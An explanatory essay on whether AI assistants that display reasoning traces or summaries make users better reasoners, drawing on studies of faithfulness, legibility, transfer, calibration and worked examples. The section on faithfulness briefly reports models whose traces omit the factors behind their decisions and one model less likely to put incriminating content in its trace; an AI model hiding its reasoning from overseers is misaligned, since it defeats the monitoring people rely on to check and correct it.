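# Do AI assistants that show their reasoning improve how their users reason?

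## The claim, and what assistants show

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, programs that generate text a fragment at a time. Many current models are reasoning models, which generate intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the answer. In the trace, which is often much longer than the answer, the model restates the problem, tries an approach, checks a result and sometimes abandons the approach. Some assistants display the trace, but more display a shortened rewriting called a reasoning summary. Some also state a level of confidence or visibly correct themselves.

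Optimists claim that people who see an assistant's reasoning become better reasoners themselves, while sceptics claim that they mainly come to trust the assistant more. Better reasoning means, roughly, that a person can solve new problems without the assistant (transfer) and has a fair idea of how often they are right (calibration). Someone could improve at both and also trust the assistant more, so the claims don't strictly exclude each other, but sceptics think users easily come to trust the assistant and mostly don't gain these skills.

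### The hopeful argument

People learn a great deal by watching someone more skilled work a problem aloud, and a reasoning trace looks a lot like that. Anthropic first made the raw trace of a Claude model visible in February 2025. *Claude's extended thinking* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that some of the company's researchers with mathematics and physics backgrounds noticed how closely the trace resembled their own way of working, with its many angles and repeated checks. Finished solutions usually hide these habits, which is one reason they are hard to teach. Showing the trace also adds almost no cost, since the model generates it whether or not anybody sees it, and customers pay the same either way, according to Anthropic's current developer documentation, *Thinking*.

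*ReTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for turning reasoning traces into interactive diagrams, cites older work on explainable AI in which showing people a system's intermediate rationales improved their mental models and helped them catch errors. This gives the claim some support, but less than it may seem, because people can understand a system better without reasoning better themselves. *ReTrace* also acknowledges that the earlier work did not directly evaluate the traces of reasoning models.

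Spelled out, the hopeful argument needs five premises:

1. The display contains sound reasoning.
2. Users read it.
3. They work through it and don't merely skim it.
4. What they gain survives when the assistant is gone.
5. The gain exceeds what they lose by delegating the work to the assistant.

All five have to hold for the same person on the same kind of task. If a student reads a sound solution closely but would have learned more by struggling with the problem alone, the first four hold, yet the student is still worse off.

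The sceptic's claim requires much less of users. They only have to notice the displayed reasoning and find it reassuring, which they can do without reading it. But if the assistant is usually right, trusting it more may be sensible, so the sceptic must also show that users come to trust wrong answers more as well as right ones, or that they gain trust instead of skill.

### One question, six displays

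The example in Anthropic's documentation is finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. The answer is 21. In the table below, the reasoning summary paraphrases Anthropic's example, and the other rows are illustrations.

| Display | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 21. |
| Full reasoning trace | Need the largest number dividing both. Try factors. 462 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 11. 1071 = 3 × 357 = 3 × 3 × 119, and 119 = 7 × 17. Shared: 3 and 7, so 21. Check with remainders. 1071 minus 2 × 462 leaves 147. 462 minus 3 × 147 leaves 21. 147 is exactly 7 × 21. Yes, 21. |
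| Reasoning summary | Uses the Euclidean algorithm: divide, keep the remainder, repeat. The remainders are 147, 21 and 0, so the answer is 21. |
| After-the-fact explanation | 21. This is right because 1071 = 21 × 51 and 462 = 21 × 22, and 51 and 22 have no common factor. |
| Answer with stated doubt | Probably 21. About 90% sure, as the division is unchecked. |
| Answer with a visible correction | 7. Wait, 3 divides both numbers as well, so 7 is too small. The answer is 21. |

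These would teach different things. The trace shows two methods and the habit of checking one against the other, but a beginner has to work out which parts matter. The summary gives one procedure that a person could copy, but it leaves out the factoring and doesn't explain why the last remainder before zero should be the answer. The after-the-fact explanation, a justification written once the answer is fixed, is the most convincing of the six and perhaps the least instructive, because it proves that 21 is correct but gives no hint of how to find it. Stated doubt teaches no arithmetic, though it may help the user know when to check. The correction shows a mistake and what exposed it.

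After-the-fact explanations can also be two-sided. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave some participants an explanation that argued both for and against the assistant's answer, on the theory that readers who see the case against it will judge more critically.

"Answer only" is rarer in practice than the table suggests. In Anthropic's example, the response itself explains the Euclidean algorithm, so the user gets a worked solution even with the thinking panel closed. Any benefit from displaying the reasoning should be measured against a well-written answer, since comparing it with the bare "21" would overstate it.

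### What the main assistants show, and why

In late 2026, none of the three large AI companies shows the full reasoning trace. Anthropic showed it in 2025 as a research preview and promised to reconsider the decision for later models. Claude now has no setting that returns the raw text. Developers get either a summary written by a different model or nothing, which is the default on newer models. Those models may also refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer. OpenAI also withholds the raw trace from developers and provides a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "thought summaries" of the model's raw thoughts. Full traces are still available from models with published weights, such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

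Consumer apps tend to put the summary behind a click. *Using extended thinking*, Anthropic's help page for Claude's users, describes a "Thinking" label with a timer and an expandable section. ChatGPT typically uses a drop-down, according to *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026). The premise that users read the display therefore assumes that they open it, whereas the timer is visible to everyone. ChatGPT has also moved a little towards revising its answers in view of the user. Since October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 can begin an answer while it is still reasoning and then add findings. OpenAI doesn't mention retractions.

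The summaries vary a lot in content. OpenAI's documentation includes one for a question about the capital of France. Apart from the word "Paris", it consists mostly of remarks about keeping the reply brief and perhaps adding some charm. A learner would get nothing from it, though the question requires little reasoning. Summaries can also be missing. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, up to 80% were missing on long simulated cyberattacks, according to a passage from OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra that The Stack quoted.

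The makers say they show reasoning mostly for transparency. In 2025 Anthropic listed trust (users can understand and check answers more easily), alignment (researchers can look for contradictions between what a model thinks and what it says) and interest. Google says it offers insight into the model's internal reasoning process. OpenAI's developer reference, as quoted in the forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, recommends summaries for debugging and understanding how the model reasons. The reasons for withholding the full text are protective. Anthropic mentions misuse, and OpenAI describes some of its handling of stored reasoning as a safeguard against distillation, the training of a rival model on a stronger model's output.

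Teaching barely comes up, except on Anthropic's help page, where one of three tips says that opening the thinking section "can be valuable for learning and verification". This doesn't directly count against the claim that seeing an assistant's reasoning improves users' own, because a feature can teach without being designed to. But nobody in this chain is obviously choosing what to show based on what readers could learn from it.

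### A record and an example

Anthropic's trust and alignment reasons depend on the trace being faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. Anthropic doubted this from the start, reporting in its 2025 post that models very often make decisions based on factors they never mention in the trace. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has more control over the content of its trace than its predecessor had and is less likely to include incriminating information there. According to The Stack, the UK institute's testers found that Astra can solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning, and that its raw reasoning was more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret.

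Training is part of the explanation. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that the published recipe for DeepSeek-R1-Zero rewards a correct answer in the right format and ignores the content of the trace. Such training favours any text that helps the model reach the answer, whether or not anyone could follow it as an argument.

Their own experiment tests soundness, which is separate from faithfulness and means that the written steps derive the answer. This is hard to check by machine in ordinary prose, so they used synthetic word problems whose generator records which quantities each step requires. They trained small models of 124 million parameters on correct, minimal solutions to problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems of up to 23. On problems of familiar length, right answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together.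 On the hardest problems, the model got 58% of answers right, but 31.6% of those right answers had invalid traces.

More than half of the invalid traces passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity. In the paper's running example, each manatee has 21 salivary glands and each salt marsh also has 21 manatees. Someone who adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands will still get the right total. A learner who copies that step will learn something false, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake.

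The gap between correct answers and valid working was even wider when Puduppully and colleagues trained models on problems paired with solutions to unrelated ones. These models still answered about 82% of familiar-length problems correctly, mostly the short ones, but never produced a valid trace.

These models are tiny by 2026 standards, and the properly trained one had trouble on problems beyond its training range, so the 31.6% can't be applied to a commercial assistant. Today's strong models handle school-level questions easily, so the reasoning they display on those questions is probably sound most of the time. It is least likely to be sound on problems near the limit of what the model can do, where the user is also least able to notice flaws.

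How much a trace's faithfulness matters depends on what the trace is for. A safety researcher checking whether a model cheated on a test, for example, needs a faithful trace, even if the reasoning it records is muddled or dishonest. A learner needs steps that are sound and imitable, meaning that the learner could take them alone next time. If a model had memorised that the answer is 21 and then wrote out the Euclidean algorithm, the text would be a false record of how the model got the answer, but it would still work as a lesson. A textbook proof is useful in the same way, even though the mathematician found the result by a messier route.

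The separation is not complete, because users also learn from the displayed reasoning when to rely on the assistant, and for that purpose faithfulness does matter. If the trace includes a careful-looking check that played no part in producing the answer, the check gives the user a false reason to trust the answer.

### Can people follow the traces that work?

Whether a person can follow a trace is separate from whether the trace is correct. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) grades traces from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility measures whether the user can follow the text, and a confused or mistaken trace can still score well on it. Coverage measures whether someone with the user's level of expertise could follow the reasoning to the same output without supplying any non-trivial step. Coverage is close to what a learner needs, because the model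 may skip a step that the learner doesn't know.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured something similar, using weak models in place of less able readers. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They cut each trace off at successive points, gave the fragment to a much weaker model and recorded whether it could finish the problem. Traces from gpt-oss-120B, the most accurate model, were the second least helpful. Across all the models, accuracy and helpfulness had a modest negative correlation of −0.39. The abstract's claim that the best performers rank lowest is stronger than the paper's own table supports. Kimi-K2-Thinking, third in accuracy, produced the most helpful traces, and DeepSeek-R1, equally accurate, was third in helpfulness.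 Traces from both were long-winded and repetitive, while models with short, tidy traces tended to help less.

A weak model finishing a half-written solution is a rough proxy for a student, and the test measures help in the moment with the trace still present. A study from August 2025 put the question to people. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked whether the traces that are best for training models are also the ones that people find readable. They took questions about which events in a person's life overlapped in time, each with the relevant facts supplied, and prepared four kinds of reasoning to go with them:

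- raw traces from DeepSeek R1, keeping only those that reached the correct answer
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words, written by GPT-4o-mini
- after-the-fact explanations, also by GPT-4o-mini
- short, verifiably correct traces that an algorithm assembled from the facts

They first trained four small models on each kind. The raw R1 traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four, and the verifiably correct traces were among the worst. Then they recruited 100 people online, 25 for each kind, and had everyone read five examples and rate them from 1 to 5. (The paper's introduction gives the number as 125; the methods section and the appendix describe four groups of 25.)

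Readers' ratings showed the opposite pattern. Asked whether they could follow each step without confusion, readers gave the raw traces 3.46, the explanations 4.28, the summaries 4.54 and the correct traces 4.84. They rated their frustration at 4.58 for the raw traces and 2.04 for the summaries. The paper calls these figures medians, but the median of whole-number ratings would be a whole or half number, so they are probably averages of some kind. The raw traces came last on every measure of readability, and those differences were statistically significant.

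This is fairly good news for the makers of the big assistants, who currently show users a summary. The summary was far easier to read than the raw text and nearly matched the verified solutions. A sceptic could reply that people may accept a text that reads smoothly without working through it. *ReTrace* also argues that summarising helps with skimming but removes detail that careful inspection and learning require. The study by Bhambri and colleagues can't settle that disagreement. Its questions were easy enough for any lay reader, its only raw traces came from one early open model, and participants rated how clear the reasoning seemed. The study didn't test whether they could then answer a new question on their own.

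## What counts as better reasoning

Measuring whether users reason better requires a testable definition of reasoning skill. The closest established concept is critical thinking, which *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Abrami, Bernard and colleagues, 2015) defines as "purposeful, self-regulatory judgment" that results in interpretation, analysis, evaluation and inference. No single test covers all of that, but four narrower abilities cover most of it.

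Suppose a newspaper reports that a town lowered its speed limit and that road accidents then fell from 100 a year to 80. A reader who works out that accidents fell by a fifth has drawn a valid conclusion. A reader who objects to the headline "Speed limit prevents 20 crashes" has spotted a flawed step, because accidents may have fallen for other reasons. A reader who then learns that accidents also fell by a tenth in nearby towns with no new limit, and becomes less sure of the effect without dismissing it, has weighed the evidence. Reasoning well also means knowing how likely one is to be right, so someone who feels 70% sure about each of many such judgments should be right about 70% of the time.

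People can have reasoning skills and not use them. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) cites research in which critical thinking skill and the disposition to think critically correlated only moderately. Seeing an assistant's reasoning might affect either one, by showing people how to check a claim or by making them more inclined to do it.

### Help, and the feeling of understanding

Assisted performance is how well a person does with the assistant available, and unassisted performance is how well the same person does without it. A student using the assistant can give the correct greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 without knowing what a divisor is, so only unassisted performance is evidence of skill.

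A fair test requires more than closing the assistant. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which concerns people who check claims with an AI system, sets out further conditions. People should judge new claims, since otherwise the test may only measure their memory of the old ones, and they should do so after a delay. Researchers should also compare them with people who did something else in the meantime, and the choice of comparison group matters a lot. If scores rose by 5 points among people who used the assistant, by 10 among people who practised alone and not at all among people who did nothing, the assistant would look helpful compared with doing nothing and harmful compared with practice. Neither comparison would show that anyone had got worse, because that requires a test at the start.

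A good starting test also helps show whether a habit improves people's reasoning or is just more common among people who already reason well. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who more often voiced their own reasoning while playing games such as Othello with an assistant did better in later rounds without it. Putting moves into words may build skill, or attentive players may both talk more and play better. The association remained after adjustment for a few measures taken before the assistant was available, such as whether the player's first move was correct. But these are weak proxies for skill at Othello, so the study can't rule out the second explanation.

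A user's feeling of understanding is even weaker evidence of better reasoning than a good assisted answer. Fernandes and colleagues cite earlier work showing that fluent explanations make people feel they understand more even when their comprehension hasn't improved. In their own experiment, people who solved logic problems with an assistant substantially overestimated their scores, whichever display they saw. Some studies still use people's feelings as the outcome. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that make people stop and think before they accept an assistant's plan. Participants who got these prompts reported more critical thinking than those who got none, but they rated themselves on a five-point scale. They may well have thought harder, but being told to think might be enough to raise the ratings.

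### Near and far transfer

Near transfer means using a learned skill on similar problems. For example, someone watches the assistant apply the Euclidean algorithm to 1071 and 462, and later finds alone that the greatest common divisor of 1260 and 594 is 18. Far transfer means using the skill on different problems. For example, someone picks up the habit of checking a result by a second method from the same reasoning trace, and months later uses it on a builder's estimate.

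Far transfer is much harder to get. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, describes an experiment in which people read about rebels who took a fortress by splitting up and converging on it from several sides. The same idea can be used to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it, but people typically fail to make the connection. Transfer can fail even when the new task is only modestly different. In *No Evidence of Transfer of Learning Between Problem-Solving Tasks*, Gabriel and Mushtaq (2026) trained people for four days on puzzles with one set of rules for transforming strings. Their solution rate, efficiency and speed improved, but the researchers found no evidence that this helped with puzzles of the same kind under different rules.

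Much of the disagreement about AI assistants arises because people mean different kinds of transfer. If users learn to repeat the methods they see, that is a benefit, though a fairly unsurprising one. The claim that assistants improve how people reason suggests something closer to far transfer, where people apply what they learned to very different problems.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose Ana answers ten questions, says she is 80% sure of each and gets six right. She is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Ben also gets six right but says 60% each time, so he is perfectly calibrated.

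The Brier score measures this as the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better.

- **Ana:** each right answer adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and each wrong one adds 0.8² = 0.64. Her score is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28.
- **Ben:** each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36. His score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24.

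If someone answers six out of ten questions correctly and states the same confidence *p* every time, their Brier score is 0.24 + (*p* − 0.6)². The second term is the penalty for miscalibration, and it is zero only when *p* is 60%. Exaggerating or hedging therefore makes the score worse, and *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) explains that this scoring rule gives people an incentive to report what they really believe.

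Ben could still do better. If he said 80% on five questions and got four of them right, and 40% on the other five and got two right, he would still have six right answers and be perfectly calibrated, but his score would fall to 0.20. He would know which of his answers to doubt, an ability that Fernandes and colleagues call metacognitive sensitivity. This ability is probably more useful than being calibrated on average for someone deciding when to check an assistant's work.

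The Brier score also improves when people know more. Someone who gets nine out of ten questions right and says 70% each time scores 0.13, much better than Ben, despite being underconfident by 20 points. A better Brier score after a month with an assistant could mean only that the person knows more, so researchers need to report accuracy and average confidence alongside it.

### What the tests miss

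The most direct tests of logic resemble the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), in which people read a short passage and choose, for example, the conclusion that follows or the flaw in the argument. Fernandes and colleagues used ten such problems and asked people to rate their confidence after each one on a 100-step slider, so the test also measured calibration. The passages contain all the information needed, so these problems don't test whether people can find evidence or judge whether a source is reliable. Ten questions also give only a rough measure of any one person's ability. Someone who would get 60% right in the long run will score between four and eight about nine times in ten.

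Cognitive reflection items test whether people question their first idea. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. These items are easy to learn, which makes them a weaker test. According to *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, studies have raised scores on the bat-and-ball problem with a short explanation, or just by having people solve a similar equation first. Someone who has seen an assistant solve one of these items could therefore do better on the rest without becoming more reflective. People can also easily have an assistant answer the items for them. *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people seven short questions of this sort and asked whether they had used AI, a check that depends on honest answers.

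Argument tests, such as the California Critical Thinking Skills Test and the Watson-Glaser appraisal, are broader. The California test has separate scores for analysis, evaluation and inference. *Critical thinking skills of Chinese students* (Qu, Chang and Fan, 2026) pooled 79 studies with 8,860 students and found an average score on the California test of about 43% of the maximum, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. However, these tests prompt people to evaluate arguments, so they don't measure whether people would evaluate an assistant's fluent answer without being prompted.

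In forecasting tests, people estimate the probability of future events and are scored against what happens. The tests measure both how well people weigh evidence and how well calibrated they are, on questions whose answers nobody can look up. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events, and the same people tended to do well throughout, which suggests skill more than luck. Political knowledge also predicted success, so the tests don't measure reasoning alone. They are also slow, and a well-reasoned forecast can turn out wrong. Over several months, it would be hard to verify that participants had worked without their AI assistants.

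### Can people learn to reason better?

The claim that AI assistants can improve how their users reason assumes that people's reasoning can be improved. The largest body of evidence on this comes from classrooms. Abrami and colleagues searched for studies from 1930 to 2009 and pooled 341 results on general critical thinking skills. On average, students who received the instruction finished 0.30 standard deviations ahead of comparison students (g = 0.30). *Critical thinking as an instructional goal* (2023), a review of this work by the German university group Clearing House Unterricht, expresses the effect as about a 60% chance that a student from the taught group scored higher than one from the comparison group.

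Weak study designs don't seem to explain the result. In the initial, wider pool of studies, true experiments averaged 0.30, compared with 0.39 for studies that tested one group before and after, according to Clearing House Unterricht's *Individual findings of the meta-analysis at a glance* (2023).

The effect was larger (0.57) when the test concerned critical thinking within the subject taught, and smaller (0.23) for disposition. These averages come from different sets of studies, so they are only loosely comparable, but the difference fits the general finding that near transfer is easier. Instruction worked best when it combined realistic problems, discussion and mentoring (also 0.57, from 19 studies). An assistant could offer all three in conversation, but a reasoning trace on its own offers at most the realistic problem.

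Later reviews are more cautious. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016) found that critical thinking improves substantially during a normal college education, but that curriculum-wide efforts to improve it don't necessarily add long-term gains. *The effects of teaching strategies on learning to think critically*, an overview of reviews about schools, rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for 16 strategies, low or very low for 21, and high for none.

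Much shorter training has worked for forecasting. The Good Judgment Project was a team in a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned its volunteers to training or no training in each of four years. The training took less than an hour and taught people, among other things, to ask how often events of a given kind happen before considering the details of the case. Trained forecasters had better Brier scores every year, by 10 to 11%, 12%, 6% and 7% in successive years. The first-year scores were 0.38 with training and 0.42 without, on an older version of the scale that runs from 0 to 2.

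The advantage lasted until the end of each tournament, many months after the training, and held on questions that ranged from missile tests to no-fly zones. This is fairly good evidence of transfer, at least within geopolitics. Other work from the project, including *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* by Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, traced part of the gain to reduced overconfidence. Forecasters who returned for another year without training were no more accurate than newcomers, although people who revised their forecasts more often tended to do better. A typical user of an AI assistant might gain less from training, because these forecasters were keen volunteers, about two-thirds of them had some graduate education in the later years, and the analysis left out anyone who attempted 30 questions or fewer.

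Debiasing training, which tries to reduce systematic errors of judgment, gives the closest comparison between learning by watching and learning by doing. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) had people either play a computer game with practice and personal feedback or watch an instructional video. Two months or more later, the games still reduced bias by at least 24% and the videos by at least 19%, including on kinds of problem that the training hadn't covered. So people can improve by watching, which is encouraging for the idea that visible AI reasoning helps users, although these videos were made to teach and a reasoning trace isn't.

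Sellier and colleagues (2019) tested one of the games outside the laboratory, in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. It targeted confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The 290 graduate students also worked on an unannounced business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, either before or after the training, depending on their timetables. Students who trained first were 19% less likely to choose the worse option, which confirmed the initial hypothesis. The effect was as strong after 43 days or more as after 11, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* (which gives the reduction as 29%). Nobody had reminded the students of the training, so they had to recognise for themselves that it applied.

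Evidence that improvements in reasoning last and carry over to new tasks is rare. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only 12 studies that adequately tested whether debiasing lasts at least two weeks, and only one of them tested transfer to different tasks and contexts. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* has since found that training high school students not to see causes that aren't there still helped six months later on a task with a different set-up.

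Given these results, AI assistants that show their reasoning could improve how their users reason, but large effects are unlikely. Instruction designed to improve reasoning tends to produce modest gains, even though it usually includes practice and feedback.

### The Bocconi and OpenAI experiment

In autumn 2025, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, ran a trial with 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan. They randomly assigned each of 13 whole classes to training in causal reasoning, access to ChatGPT, both or neither (*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, 2026).

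The training was a game with 12 two-choice questions about policies in an imaginary city. It taught students to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each link should hold, and state when it would fail. Students saw examples before each set of questions and got feedback after every answer. The other students answered questions about the same city without lessons or feedback.

Everyone then wrote about 180 words of advice on how the university could get its 144,000 alumni to notice and buy its branded merchandise. Students with access to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could use it in another browser tab. Those who had played the training game also saw a reminder to use the skills they had learned.

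Three trained graders, who didn't know which condition each text came from, scored each text from 1 to 5 on how well it would raise awareness and sales. GPT-5 scored the reasoning in each text from 1 to 5, and other models counted the ideas. The table gives the estimated effects in points or number of ideas.

| Outcome | Training alone | ChatGPT alone | Extra effect of having both |
|---|---|---|---|
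| Graded quality | −0.11 | +0.86 | +0.08 |
| Coherent logic | +0.07 | +0.21 | +0.23 |
| Explaining why a plan would work | +0.24 | −0.01 | +0.13 |
| Stating when it would fail | +0.87 | +0.03 | +0.20 |
| Number of ideas | +0.35 | +2.25 | +0.69 |

ChatGPT raised the grade by 0.86 points, from an estimated 2.09 for students with neither ChatGPT nor training. Training didn't raise the grade, but students who received it said more about why their ideas should work and much more about when they wouldn't. Their ideas also varied more from student to student, and ChatGPT alone had little effect on this variety.

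The grading scheme explains part of the contrast. It rewarded suggestions such as alumni newsletters, reunion discounts and international shipping, so a student who spent two sentences on the conditions under which a plan would fail had fewer words left for what earned marks. Texts that stated such conditions got lower grades, other things being equal. Style, logic and ideas account for only part of the ChatGPT effect, which fell from 0.86 to 0.36 when the researchers controlled for them but stayed statistically significant.

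The main comparisons are probably sound, but their precision is less certain. The researchers assigned whole classes but calculated margins of error from 50 smaller groups within them. Students in one class share a teacher and a room, so this method may overstate the results' precision. ChatGPT's large effect on grades would probably hold up under a stricter calculation, but the small negative effect of training might not.

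Two of the trial's groups wrote without ChatGPT, so the trial does show that a short lesson in causal reasoning changed unassisted writing on a new topic. But they wrote straight after the lesson, with a reminder, which is a much easier test than the one Sellier and colleagues set. The students played the training game before anyone could use ChatGPT, so their scores in it don't measure ChatGPT's effect.

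Nobody who had used ChatGPT was later tested without it, so the trial can't show whether using it improved or harmed anyone's reasoning. The researchers write that they "cannot say" whether the better content reflected knowledge that students had acquired or merely output they had obtained.

Two optimistic readings need the same caution. The researchers conclude that students keep using a trained skill when a capable tool is available, because students with both aids still explained in their texts why plans would work and when they would fail. Those students may have worked this out themselves or asked ChatGPT to add it. Knowing what to ask for is useful, but it is a different skill. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) adds that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments", since they still had to choose what to ask and what to submit. But a student who pasted in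 the question and submitted the first reply would also have made those choices.

A second case some weeks later, with nobody allowed to use ChatGPT, would have shown whether its users had learned anything. It still wouldn't have tested the effect of displayed reasoning, because GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model and doesn't produce a separate reasoning trace.

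## What learners gain from worked examples

The best psychological case for learning from an assistant's reasoning comes from research on worked examples, which are problems presented with their full solutions. This research mainly finds that beginners often learn more from studying a solution than from looking for one themselves. That supports the premise of the hopeful argument that is hardest to defend, that users gain more from reading the assistant's reasoning than they lose by not doing the work. If beginners learn little from struggling alone, they don't lose much by skipping it.

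### Why studying a solution can beat finding one

Many mathematics teachers used to assume that people learn to solve problems by solving a lot of them. In 1985 the psychologists John Sweller and Graham Cooper tested an alternative in five experiments on school algebra. They suspected that skill depends on recognising types of problem. According to reading notes by the independent researcher Andy Matuschak, this idea came partly from research on chess experts. Their first experiment supported the idea, as more experienced students remembered equations better and were better at telling apart equations that look alike but need different solutions.

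In the other four experiments, some students studied worked examples while others solved problems in the usual way. Those who had studied examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors.

Sweller's explanation grew into cognitive load theory. Working memory, which holds whatever a person is currently thinking about, has room for only about seven items, and fewer when the person has to do something with them. A student who doesn't know how to rearrange (*a* + *b*)/*c* = *d* to find *a* must keep in mind the equation, the goal, the difference between them, a possible next move and what that move would lead to. The student may reach *a* = *cd* − *b* with no capacity left to notice that clearing the fraction first worked. A worked example removes the search by showing that the next move is to multiply both sides by *c*, so the student can use the freed capacity to understand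 why.

The student eventually stores a schema, an organised piece of knowledge such as "clear the fraction, then isolate the letter". Kalyuga (2007) explains in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* that a schema can combine many details into a single item in working memory, so experts can handle problems that overwhelm beginners. Until learners have the schema, outside guidance can take its place. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because researchers often measure mental load by asking people how hard they found the task.

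The effect is well established in mathematics. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) pooled 181 results from 55 studies, from primary school to university. Worked examples improved performance by 0.48 standard deviations on average, whether students used them to learn a method or to practise it. That gives a student who studied examples about a 63% chance of outscoring one who didn't. The effect is larger than the 0.30 that Abrami and colleagues found for teaching critical thinking, but a mathematics test is usually much closer to what the students have just learned.

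### Explaining the steps to oneself

Students who have studied an example often can't solve a slightly different problem, as Sweller and Cooper's experiments also showed. In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues suspected that many students didn't understand the examples, which tend to list actions without giving reasons. In one from a physics textbook, a block hangs from three strings that meet in a knot. The solution treats the knot as the body the forces act on, without explaining why it should be the knot and not the block. (All three strings pull on the knot and it stays still, so the three forces must cancel.) A student can follow every line and still be unable to solve the problem when the strings hang differently.

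The researchers recruited eight students with no college physics and had them study textbook chapters until they could answer questions on the material. The students talked aloud while reading three worked examples, then solved 12 problems similar to the examples and 7 harder ones from the end of the chapter. The four best students averaged 82% on the problems and the other four averaged 46%. While reading, the best students had made about 15.5 remarks per example that justified a step, for instance by giving its purpose or the conditions under which it applies, compared with 2.75 for the others. The best students had also spent nearly twice as long on each example.

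This kind of remark is a self-explanation, a learner's own account of why each step of a solution holds. A study of eight students, sorted by their final scores, can't show that self-explanation caused the success, since able students may explain more anyway. Later experiments tested for cause by prompting some learners to explain and not others, usually at random. Bisra (2020), in *Inducing self-explanation*, pooled 69 results from 64 reports on 5,917 people and found that prompted learners did better by 0.55 standard deviations.

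Six studies in the same analysis are more relevant to AI assistants because their comparison groups read a ready-made explanation of the same points, much as a user reads an assistant's. The learners who explained things for themselves still did better, but by a smaller margin of 0.35. Part of the advantage of self-explanation may come from extra time, though most studies in the analysis didn't report how long learners took. The average effect was 0.72 where the self-explainers took longer and 0.41 where both groups took equally long, but that difference could be due to chance. In one study that Bisra describes, the comparison group spent the extra time practising more mathematics problems, and the two groups then did about equally well.

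The gains may also fade. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found small to moderate gains on tests straight after the lesson, but much more limited evidence for gains in classrooms or after a delay.

It is also unclear whether prompts help people studying worked examples. Bisra found an average gain of 0.36 in eight studies, but Barbieri and colleagues found that examples with prompts helped less than examples without them. Barbieri's comparison is probably mostly between different studies, which may differ in other ways. Prompts also vary in quality. In Bisra's data, prompts to define or elaborate a concept had a large effect (0.87), while prompts to reflect on one's own planning or performance had an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero (0.19).

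An alternative is to include the missing reasons in the example, so learners don't have to work them out. Van Gog, Paas and Van Merriënboer (2006), in *Effects of Process-Oriented Worked Examples on Troubleshooting Transfer Performance*, tried this with 61 Dutch vocational students learning to find faults in simulated electrical circuits. Some students solved problems and others studied worked examples. Half of each group also received "process information", which explained how to choose each step and why it works. It included habits such as measuring the circuit again after a repair, in case there was a second fault.

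This experiment is probably the closest classroom parallel to a reasoning trace, since the added text gave the thinking that an ordinary solution leaves out. As expected, students who studied worked examples mostly did better on new circuits than those who solved problems. Students reported more mental effort during training when they were given the process information, but those who received it with their examples did no better on new circuits. With only about 15 students in each of the four conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the students had explanations written for their level and were tested on related problems straight afterwards, which are more favourable conditions than a typical assistant user gets.

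### Levels of engagement

Chi later generalised the work on self-explanation, with Ruth Wylie, into a scale with four levels of engagement. Applied to an assistant's displayed reasoning, they look roughly like this:

- **Passive:** the user reads the reasoning.
- **Active:** the user does something with the text without adding to it, such as copying out a step.
- **Constructive:** the user produces something that isn't in the text, such as a reason for a step.
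- **Interactive:** the user and a partner build on each other's contributions.

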